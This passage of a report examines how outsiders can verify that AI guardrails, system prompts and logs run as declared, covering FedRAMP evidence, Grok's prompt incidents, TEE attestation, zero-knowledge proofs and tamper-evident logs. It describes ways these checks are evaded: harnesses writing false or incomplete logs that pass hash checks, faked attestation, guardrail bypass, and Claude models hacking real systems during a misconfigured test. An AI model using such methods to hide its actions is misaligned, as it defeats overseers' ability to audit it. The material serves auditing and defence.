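A second method can expose a fault in the first. If OPA finds no public buckets in the bank's files but AWS Config finds one on the live platform, somebody has to explain the difference. Two scripts that start from the same incomplete list of buckets would also count as two methods, but comparing their results would not reveal the missing buckets.

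FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires Class C providers to supply daily figures for each indicator, going back up to a year where they have them. An agency can use this history to see whether a provider fixed its problems well before the audit or only just before it.

Assessors have to do more than read this evidence. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes verification from validation, using the example of a firewall. To verify the firewall, the provider shows that the rules for blocking traffic are in place, preferably by letting the assessor see how it deploys them from an official source. To validate it, the provider shows that the firewall actually blocks traffic, for instance with figures on what it blocked and let through. In the bank's case, verification corresponds to the claim that the bank installed the declared safeguards, and validation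 to the claim that they worked.

The assessor must then check both points at a technical level. FedRAMP tells assessors to review the underlying code where appropriate and not to rely on documents or screenshots alone. A screenshot of a green tick would not reveal either problem in the Rego policy above, but an assessor who read the code would have a good chance of spotting the missing "public-read-write" case and could ask what happens when the list of buckets is empty.

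Code review is also the main defence against false evidence. A dishonest provider could write a script that always returns "true", or buy a compliance product that does much the same. FedRAMP holds providers responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, including material from outside tools and advisers. But it requires an independent assessment only once a year, and between assessments agencies depend on scripts that the provider runs and could change.

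### What the pilots found

FedRAMP tested 20x in two pilots. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete packages submitted between the end of May and the middle of August 2025. Reviewers finished only 13 by the end of September because FedRAMP had not expected so many, and a government shutdown then delayed the rest. FedRAMP concluded that the indicators could show a service's security in near real time, but it also found that the packages ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, as saying that too many submissions "were not good enough".

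FedRAMP restricted entry to the second pilot and raised the standard from low to moderate. It had hoped to authorise ten services by mid-December 2025, but the pilot ran from November to the end of March. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). It authorised a first group, limited to three providers, on 6 March, and six more services by 27 April.

Reviews went faster when the provider had clearly defined what would count as a failure, when the data followed a consistent format, and when the assessor had reviewed the code behind the checks. So reading the code may save time overall, at least for the government's reviewers. But assessors told FedRAMP that they weren't sure how deeply to test or how much of a service to cover, so two assessors could both report that they had reviewed the code and mean quite different things.

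Teuscher's paper is the most detailed account from a participant. He led several submissions to the first pilot. At that time the indicators had 51 requirements, and FedRAMP aimed to automate the checks for at least 80% of them. His team needed only one or two full-time engineers. Most of the evidence came through programming interfaces and automated processes, and a machine-readable file replaced the long written plan.

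This is encouraging, but Teuscher gives no comparable staffing figure for Rev5, and his team had advantages that others may lack. It used AI tools and could build on earlier audits, and he had worked for a company that sells compliance software. He also found it "extremely successful" to reuse the same security measures and evidence across several standards, whereas FedRAMP reported that no participant was interested in actively reusing assessments made under other standards. Companies may have been willing to reuse their own evidence but not auditors' conclusions.

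A year later, full automation was still uncommon. Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026), an article by a firm that sells these assessments, classes most providers as "partially automated". For these providers, the firm's assessors have to document in detail where the automation stops and whether the results are accurate. They review scripts and code live instead of collecting the evidence in advance. According to Schellman, FedRAMP reportedly sent back pilot packages that were less than about 70% automated.

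Schellman's assessors also look at whether a check covers everything it should. If a provider claims to have fully automated its check for multi-factor authentication, that check has to cover the website, the mobile app and the company's private network.

Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to earn Class C certification under the final rules. Seven services had Class A certification, and nearly 100 had begun the process. OpenAI's ChatGPT was among the services that had earned Class C during the pilot.

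These certifications are evidence about the security of a cloud service. The indicators cover areas such as network traffic, user accounts, logging and recovery from failures. An agency that buys a certified chatbot can be more confident that strangers won't read its files, but it learns little about whether a filter on the chatbot's answers works. We also can't tell from the pilots whether 20x services have fewer breaches than Rev5 ones, because FedRAMP's published material on the pilots covers submissions, reviews and lessons learned.

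### What became binding for older authorisations

FedRAMP also wants machine-readable evidence from the more than 500 cloud services certified under Rev5. Descriptions of what these services must do are often wrong because FedRAMP changed its position twice in six months. Its early 2026 proposal, RFC-0024, was the strictest version. Most public comments expressed deep concern about it, and FedRAMP promised looser requirements and more time in its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). The Consolidated Rules then set the binding requirements.

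| Document | What existing Rev5 services would have to supply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| RFC-0024 (early 2026, proposal) | The full package in an approved machine-readable format, such as OSCAL | First annual assessment after 30 September 2026, with loss of certification after 30 September 2027 |
| Notice of 25 March 2026 (interim) | Full machine-readable data for Class D, and mostly simple structured text for the other classes | Annual assessment following 1 November 2027 |
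| Consolidated Rules (June 2026, binding) | A package overview and a security decision record, each in JSON and in a form people can read | 1 July 2027 for the overview and 1 August 2027 for the record, plus a grace period |

According to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines*, the grace period for both documents lasts until the first independent assessment that starts after the deadline. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* sets a final limit of 1 February 2028, after which any service that does not fully follow the rules loses its certification. Companies applying for a new Rev5 certification must comply from 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will not accept new applications after 11 June 2027.

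OSCAL is not compulsory. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* describes a move from Word and Excel templates to simplified JSON documents, with OSCAL as an option in some cases. Vendors' pages can suggest otherwise. GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP Changed Its Vocabulary — and Its Operating Model*, for instance, lists "OSCAL or revoked" for 30 September 2027, which was the date in the proposal.

The binding rules also require less automation than the term "machine-readable" might imply. For each control, FedRAMP asks Rev5 providers for a short summary, a status such as "implemented" or "planned", and an account of how they and their assessor checked it. Only 20x requires specific numbers of automated methods. A Rev5 provider could therefore type its statement about storage buckets by hand and save it as JSON, although FedRAMP encourages providers to fill in these documents from live data. Most Rev5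 packages can also go a year between updates, while a Class C package under 20x must be no more than two weeks out of date.

The requirement that assessors examine the measures themselves, and the code where appropriate, may matter more than the change of format. It applies to Rev5 as well as to 20x. If assessors follow it, they will check even a hand-typed sentence about storage buckets against the buckets themselves.

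### What carries over to AI guardrails

Machine checking works well for storage buckets because a third party can read the settings, the tests have yes-or-no answers, companies share a catalogue of controls, and recognised assessors examine the results.

The first condition is probably the most important. When an auditor asks whether the bank's bucket was public on Wednesday, the answer comes from Amazon, which would gain little by hiding the bank's mistake. If the bank built its fraud filter on Amazon Bedrock, the auditor could ask Amazon for the guardrail's settings too. But if the filter is part of the application company's own code, the answer comes from that company, which might be at fault.

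Yes-or-no tests work for some guardrails. OPA can decide whether a payment needs an employee's approval as easily as it can decide whether a storage bucket is public. It can also confirm that the fraud filter's threshold is 0.5, but it can't determine whether that threshold stops enough fraud.

Many controls in the NIST catalogue have blanks for a number or a time limit. FedRAMP used to fill in most of these but now generally leaves them to each provider. As a result, two providers can meet the same control with settings of very different strictness, and an auditor needs the values as well as the control's identifier. The same would be true of any AI catalogue that required a fraud filter without specifying a threshold.

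| Condition | Storage buckets | AI guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that a third party can read | Yes. The cloud platform can report the live setting and its history. | Partly. A platform such as Bedrock can report the settings of guardrails it hosts. Others are in the application's own files and code. |
| Yes-or-no tests | Yes, for each setting. | Partly. They work for exact conditions and for the value of a threshold, but not for what a classifier will block or how a model will apply a policy in ordinary language. |
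| Shared catalogue of controls | Yes. Federal suppliers use the NIST catalogue and the Key Security Indicators. | Partly. The Cloud Security Alliance has a catalogue for AI, but a shared objective does not settle the threshold or the test. |
| Accredited assessors | Yes. FedRAMP recognises independent assessment firms. | Partly. Accredited firms certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, which mainly concerns how a company manages AI and not what a particular filter did. |

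## How can an outsider know that the declared configuration was running?

For many guardrails and system prompts, no third party like Amazon can report the live settings. An outsider therefore has to start from what the company publishes or writes down, which can differ from what its machines are running.

### Grok's published prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open for them to read. It told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation.

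On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised tighter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said this would let the public review every change.

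Readers could check the published text closely because GitHub keeps each version and marks the changed words. In July 2025, for instance, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an edit in which xAI told Grok not to search X or the web when a user asked about its identity or preferences. xAI later added "even when asked".

Readers could not check whether Grok received only the published prompts. On 7 July xAI updated code that prepares Grok's instructions, and the update restored old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. It stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that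 this line appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

xAI may still have published its official prompt faithfully, since by its own account the old instructions came in through other code. Willison also noted that xAI updated the GitHub copy by hand, and he urged it to automate this so that the copy would change whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Automation would prevent delays and forgotten updates. But if the software copied only the official file, it would have missed the July lines too. To catch those, xAI would have had to record the final text that reached the model, after every program had added its part.

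An outsider can also ask the chatbot to print its prompt. The answer at least comes from the live system, but the chatbot may get it wrong. When a user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison warned that the model might have found the regular Grok 4 prompt by searching.

Even this much openness was unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight leading developers, xAI and Anthropic, published system prompts for their main products. Anthropic's prompts covered its own Claude apps but not the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, so they would have been little help to an auditor of the bank.

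### An honest mistake about internet access

Declared and actual settings can also differ when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into the machines of fictional companies. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

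A hash of the prompt would not have helped here, because the models received exactly the prompt that Anthropic had written, including the incorrect sentence about internet access. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

An auditor can apply this idea by testing a setting instead of only reading it. If the bank declares that a server has no internet access, the auditor can try to open an outside website from that server. If the bank declares a threshold of 0.5, the auditor can send the filter a message that should score 0.7 and see whether it gets through. Such a test shows what the setting was on that machine at that moment.

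### Six kinds of evidence

Companies can offer several kinds of evidence that a configuration was running. The table ranks them roughly by how hard they would be for a dishonest company to fake.

| Evidence | What it adds | Whom or what the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company's statement | A claim that someone can later hold the company to | The company's honesty, and its knowledge of its own systems |
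| Published hash | Fixes which file the company declared | The company, for everything that happened after it declared the file |
| Signed release record | Links a version to a time and a set of servers | Whoever controls the release software and the signing key |
| Inspection by an auditor | An independent person sees the live setting | The auditor, and the company not to change the setting before or after the visit |
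| Remote attestation | Hardware identifies the code that it loaded | The hardware maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and whoever reviewed the code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows mathematically that a particular computation produced the output | The cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and whoever confirmed that the computation was the declared one |

Each time the bank's release software installed a version of the configuration, it would create a signed release record. The software would list the configuration's hash, the time, the servers and the person who approved the change, then sign the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could detect later edits to the record. But the record would not reveal configuration drift, because changes made directly on a live server don't go through the release software.

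A signature is also of little use to an outsider who can't check it. Ansari notes that Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning. Those signatures let each company's own systems recognise the text when a customer sends it back, but a third party can't use them to verify where the text came from.

Inspection can reveal things that no automated proof would cover, such as the old phone app whose messages bypass the bank's filter. An inspector can also question staff. After the test incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent AI evaluator, read transcripts and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. But an inspector who visits on Monday could easily miss last week's change to the threshold, so an auditor may want both inspection, for its breadth, and some form of continuous proof.

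### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware-protected memory where code runs isolated from the machine's operator. Even an administrator with full control of the operating system should not be able to read or alter its contents. Remote attestation is a signed statement from a TEE that identifies the code loaded into it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes such a system for funding bodies and explains the procedure. When a program starts in the TEE, the hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the program's initial code and configuration. The outsider sends a nonce, a number used only once. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

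The outsider then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the approved software, and that the nonce is the one they sent. Without the nonce, the bank could loosen its filter and keep showing outsiders a report from before the change.

If the measured software had included both the fraud filter and its threshold of 0.5, the engineer could have raised the threshold to 0.9 only by starting a version with a different measurement. Anyone who requested a report on Wednesday would have seen the mismatch.

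This works only if the threshold is fixed when the program starts. If the program instead fetched the threshold from a database every minute, the engineer could change it there without changing the measurement. Somebody therefore has to check the code for every setting that can change after the program starts. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one of the main TEE designs, makes the related point that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

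### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use remote attestation to prove that an agent's response passed through a particular guardrail. They assume that the developer may have skipped the guardrail or set it up wrongly, and that the developer wants to keep the agent itself secret. The system has five steps:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and its configuration inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
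2. The developer loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so nobody outside needs to see it.
3. A user sends a message. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, obtains a response, and computes a hash from the message and the response together.
4. The TEE puts the measurement and this hash into a document and signs it.
5. The user checks the signature against the TEE platform's published key, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code, and recomputes the hash from the message and the response.

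If everything matches, the user knows that this response to this message came out of the wrapper containing that guardrail. The user can do the check offline, without access to the developer's machines.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the agent's model. The system ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They then tampered with it by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the response shown to the user 100 times. The user's check caught every change.

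Hashes and signatures should catch all such changes, so the result mainly shows that Jin and colleagues built the system correctly. The tests did not include subtler tricks, such as an agent designed to get harmful answers past an intact guardrail.

The system was noticeably slower than the same software outside a TEE. Jin and colleagues measured average times with two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that checks facts by searching the web.

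| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's response in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Signing the document took another 97.8 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5.1. A customer asking about a lost card would probably not mind an extra second.

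The machine cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that could run the same agent. A larger machine was needed because the whole guardrail program and its supporting software have to fit in the TEE's memory. The monthly cost is about $140 instead of $8, a difference that might matter to a hobbyist but would be negligible for a bank. The ratio would probably be lower for a busy service that needed large machines anyway.

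### What the proof leaves out

Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a third-party service that gives access to many companies' models. So the proof covers the call and what the wrapper did with the answer, but not which model produced the answer. If someone at the other end swapped in a weaker classifier, the measurement would stay the same.

Jin and colleagues say that the wrapper can confirm it has reached the genuine service, but they leave the user to decide whether to trust that service. The bank would have the same problem with a guardrail on Amazon Bedrock, since only Amazon knows when it changes the classifier. Running the classifier inside a TEE would solve this problem, but it would require a more powerful machine.

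Another gap is that the agent stays private, including its system prompt, so Proof-of-Guardrail would not have revealed the extra instructions to Grok's users in July 2025. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also bypass the guardrail after the hardware has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts and other material that cannot run as code.

Their demonstration on the messaging app Telegram gives weaker evidence than the full design because its hash covers only the response. In the example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. The signed document proves that the agent gave this advice under the guardrail, but not what the user asked. A dishonest developer could take a signed "yes, that is safe" from one conversation and display it under a different question.

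The agent in the demonstration also produces a proof only when it chooses to or when a user asks, so a valid proof for one response is no evidence about the others. An auditor would need complete logs to know about those.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety, since a guardrail that runs as declared can still make mistakes. Their system's guardrail also has to be open source, so a malicious developer can practise against a copy until harmful answers get through.

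For that reason, the bank might not want to publish its fraud filter. It could perhaps show the code to an auditor in confidence instead, and the auditor could publish the approved measurement. Customers would have to trust the auditor's reading of the code, but they could check for themselves that the approved version was running.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses TEEs to prove a different claim, that the model a user is talking to is the one an auditor tested. The design addresses a common standoff in which the developer won't hand over the model and the auditor won't hand over the test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them.

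In an optional first step, the developer loads the model into a TEE, which makes a compressed version and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a document that links the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. This document goes into a public log. When someone uses the model, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It then returns each answer with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

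Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts for each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarisation and toxic content. The TEE had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs such models, and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without a TEE.

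The signed link proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the full model 58.9%. An auditor who tested the compressed model and let the developer deploy the full one would be assuming that the difference didn't matter for safety.

The two systems cover different parts of a deployment. Attestable Audits would show the bank's auditor which model answered a customer and how it scored, but would not cover the approval rule for new addresses. Proof-of-Guardrail could cover that rule but not the model. It also adapts more easily to change, since a developer can switch to another well-tested guardrail without repeating an audit. To attest the whole path of a request, the bank would need to measure its application code and guardrails, and its suppliers would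 need to attest the classifier and the main model.

### Larger models and ordinary chips

Attestable Audits had a high cost mostly because it ran the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that running it on GPUs with TEE support might cost about 5 times as much as ordinary use. A newer survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports that the encrypted link between a protected processor and a protected NVIDIA GPU adds less than 7% overhead for a Llama model of the same size, and almost none for one about nine times larger. Cost is therefore no longer a strong argument against attesting a model.

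Availability is a bigger obstacle. In September 2026, Ansari found that none of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered attested answers through the interfaces where they sell access to models, although Amazon and Google rent out TEEs for other purposes. He attributes this to the suppliers' product decisions, not to missing technology, and expects that they could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attestation. For now the bank could attest its own wrapper, as Jin and colleagues did, but its calls to the main model would probably go to a service without attestation.

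Other researchers are trying to avoid the need for a TEE that can hold a whole model. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which an ordinary, untrusted GPU does the heavy calculation for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. A small program in a TEE checks the results before using them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer of a private model picks parts of a past computation, and a TEE recalculates only those parts.

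Spot checks like these take little effort but can miss small amounts of cheating. If a supplier had falsified 1% of the parts and the customer checked 100 at random, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%. With 500 checks, it would be more than 99%.

### How far to trust a TEE

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues mention side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, and attacks that interfere with a running TEE or give it false information about where its data sits in memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these faults with updates. Because the measurement also covers the underlying system software, an outsider can reject reports from machines that still run the faulty version.

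Physical access is harder to deal with. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to keep out even an attacker who could handle the machine, but relying on it no longer looks safe for TEEs in general. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that with physical access they passed attestation checks, including NVIDIA's, for programs that had no TEE protection. They advise users to make sure they can trust their cloud host. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's design has always assumed that whoever houses the machine will not attack the hardware.

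Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that a full remedy would require new processor hardware and that waiting for it is not realistic. He proposes checking who manages the machine instead. Each processor has a unique identifier, and an organisation that guards its machines well can sign a certificate for each one. The outsider checks the usual attestation report and then confirms that its identifier matches the one in the certificate. In Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, this added about 5 milliseconds.

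The certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have access to that organisation's own machines. If the bank's assistant runs in Amazon's data centre, the bank's engineers can't touch the hardware, so faking a report this way would take help from inside Amazon. If the bank runs its own servers, the company under audit has the physical access that the attack requires, and a certificate proving that the machines belong to the bank would not reassure an auditor. An auditor should therefore ask where the machines are before giving much weight to their reports.

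Amazon both designs the Nitro Enclaves TEE and houses the machines, so an outsider has to trust Amazon for both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which result to believe. But each additional TEE receives a copy of the secret model and test questions, and one compromised TEE is enough to leak them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

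A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust hardware. The supplier first publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a hash of the model's internal numbers, or weights. When the model answers a question, the supplier also provides a mathematical proof that the model matching the commitment produced that answer from that question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

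*NanoZK* (2026) divides this work by layer. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The supplier publishes a hash of the numbers at each layer's boundaries and proves that the layer turned its incoming numbers into its outgoing ones. The outsider accepts the answer only if every layer's proof passes and the commitment matches the announced model. A supplier that secretly replaced even one layer with one that needs less computation should fail the check. Because the layers' proofs are independent, many machines can produce them at the same time.

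The difficulty is the amount of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a small 2023 model, Llama 2 7B. One proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. The paper's own method is far faster, and its check takes about 12 milliseconds, because it examines only the numbers along selected paths through the model. However, its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and they reveal the weights along those paths.

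*Sable* (November 2026) reports that a full proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. Its ordinary software takes 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and write 16 more, and the proof takes about a minute and a half. Two months earlier, Ansari had put the cost at "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability" and said the technique needed roughly 5 to 10 more years of research. That assessment now looks too pessimistic for some uses.

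A supplier could, for example, prove that a sample of its answers came from the declared model. If proving an answer costs 50 times as much as producing it, proving 1% of them would add about half to the supplier's computing bill. An outsider would have to choose the sample after the supplier had given and committed to its answers, since otherwise the supplier could use the declared model only for the answers it expected to prove.

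Proving that the bank's fraud filter ran would probably take even less computation, because classifiers tend to be much smaller than the models they protect. The bank could prove that the declared classifier gave the customer's message a score of 0.2, and anyone can see that 0.2 is below 0.5. But if her message had come from the old phone app and bypassed the filter, there would be no score to prove.

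## Can logs show that the safeguards were applied to every request?

To find out how many messages skipped the filter, an auditor needs records of all the bank's traffic and some way to tell what is missing from them.

### What a log entry should contain

A good entry lets someone work out, months later, why the software treated a request as it did. The bank's fraud filter might have written this one on the Wednesday when the threshold was too high:

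```
{
  "time": "2026-11-18T10:02:14Z",
  "request_id": "req-58213",
  "config_hash": "a41c...7d",
  "classifier": "fraud-filter 3.2",
  "rule": "fraud-input-1",
  "threshold": 0.9,
  "score": 0.7,
  "outcome": "passed",
  "override": null
}
```

The auditor can compare the configuration hash with the versions the bank declared, and use the request identifier to find the same message in other systems. The classifier's version needs its own field because the configuration file often omits it. If an employee had reversed the filter's decision, the last field would hold the employee's name and the time.

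Recording the threshold as well as the hash can expose configuration drift, even though the hash already identifies the file that contains the threshold. For example, an entry might pair a threshold of 0.9 with the hash of a file that sets it to 0.5.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a similar example. A payment scores 0.72, passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators need both numbers to ask whether the classifier misjudged the payment or the threshold was too lenient. In systems like this, different programs often log the score and the threshold in different formats and keep them for different lengths of time, so one number may be gone by the time investigators need it.

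Amazon Bedrock can already produce much of this. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* describes how CloudTrail, Amazon's service for logging activity in a customer's account, records guardrail checks. The sample entry shows that a violence filter blocked the input with high confidence, and it includes the time, a request identifier, and the guardrail's identifier and version. It doesn't include the classifier's version, and the auditor would have to look up the filter's strength under that version of the guardrail.

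CloudTrail leaves these entries out by default, and customers pay extra to include them. When only a guardrail set by the wider organisation applies, the entry shows "ENFORCED" instead of the version. When several guardrails check the same message, the entry lists all their results without linking each result to a guardrail. A separate trace can supply the missing information if someone has kept it, since AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* includes fields for the identifier, version and owner of the guardrail applied.

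### Making changes detectable

A dishonest bank could edit Wednesday's entries before the auditor arrived. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, and the simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(entry 2 + h1)
h3 = hash(entry 3 + h2)
```

If the bank changes a score in entry 1, h1 changes, and so do h2 and h3. An auditor who received h3 before the change will see that it no longer matches. But if nobody outside the bank has a copy of h3, the bank can edit entry 1, recompute the hashes and present a chain that looks intact. The bank therefore needs to send the latest hash, which engineers call a checkpoint, to an outsider regularly, perhaps every hour.

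According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file it delivers, and every hour it lists the new hashes in a signed "digest" file. Each digest also contains the previous digest's hash and signature, so deleting one leaves a visible break in the sequence. Amazon holds the signing key, so the bank can't forge a replacement even though the files are in its own storage.

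AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* adds that the service delivers an empty digest for an hour with no activity. An auditor can therefore tell an hour with no activity from one whose digest is missing. If the bank switches this protection off on 2 January and on again on 10 January, the log files delivered in between will have no digests. AWS's checking tool works backwards through the chain and reports any period it can't validate. The auditor would know that the bank's evidence has a gap, but not what happened during it.

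With a long hash chain, checking one entry against a later checkpoint means recomputing every hash in between. A Merkle tree is much quicker. It combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains:

```
           root
         /      \
      h12        h34
     /   \      /   \
   h1     h2  h3     h4
```

Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The bank supplies entry 3 along with h4 and h12. The auditor computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the root, entry 3 was in the log, unaltered, when the bank published the root.

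This proof needed two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a proof for a log of a million entries (about 2^20) needs about 20 hashes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 agent actions, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. A Merkle tree needs outside checkpoints as much as a hash chain does, because someone with full control of the machine could rewrite the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang's system does not protect against this.

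Web browsers already rely on Merkle trees to monitor the certificates that identify websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) lets anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate later demand proof that the log includes it. If the log's operator can't provide the proof, that is evidence that the log isn't working properly. A bank could do the same by sending a signed receipt with every reply. Customers could then catch the bank deleting entries, and a reply without a receipt would suggest that the request was never logged.

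### Requests that never reached the log

None of these techniques detects a message that the bank's software failed to log. The old phone app sends messages around the filter, and if it also bypasses the logging code, those messages will be missing from the log even though every hash and signature is correct.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that logs alone cannot show that the safeguards were applied to every request. The proof compares two possible versions of last week. In the first, every request passed through the filter. The second was identical except that one extra request bypassed both the filter and the log. The bank's log is the same in both versions, so an auditor who had only the bank's own records could not tell them apart, and could never justifiably conclude that the filter checked everything.

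Some designers of tamper-evident logs acknowledge that these logs may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal". Kainan and Hershman (2026) warn in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is accurate or includes every relevant fact.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on coding agents. The program that runs an agent and calls its tools, known as a harness, usually writes the log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

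Gaps also arose without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply without logging it or the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps, either for this reason or because the harness rejected a call with an invalid argument. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

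Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much. The best-performing AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

### One gateway for all traffic

One remedy is for the bank to send every request through a gateway, a program that applies the filter and writes the log, and to give the model's password only to the gateway. The old phone app would then stop working until someone connected it to the gateway, which is inconvenient but much safer than letting it skip the filter.

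As with a storage bucket, an auditor can read the settings that show who holds the password and which machines the network allows to contact the model. But the auditor also has to look for a second password, or an account with another model supplier that nobody mentioned.

Amazon Bedrock requires a guardrail on every call only if the customer sets it up that way. *Implementing a serverless architecture to detect absence of Guardrails in Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS blog post by Chakraborty, shows how a company can find the calls that lacked one. Bedrock logs each call to the model, and a small program checks the log for signs of a guardrail. If there are none, the program records the call and emails an alert, with at most one alert a day for each user or role. A large company can collect the results from many teams' accounts in one place. The method detects gaps only after the fact, and it misses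 calls from accounts that aren't connected to it.

### Comparing the log with someone else's records

The bank's filter log is much stronger evidence if the auditor can compare it with a record that the bank doesn't write. One candidate is the model supplier's bill, since the supplier wants to charge for every call, and another is network records.

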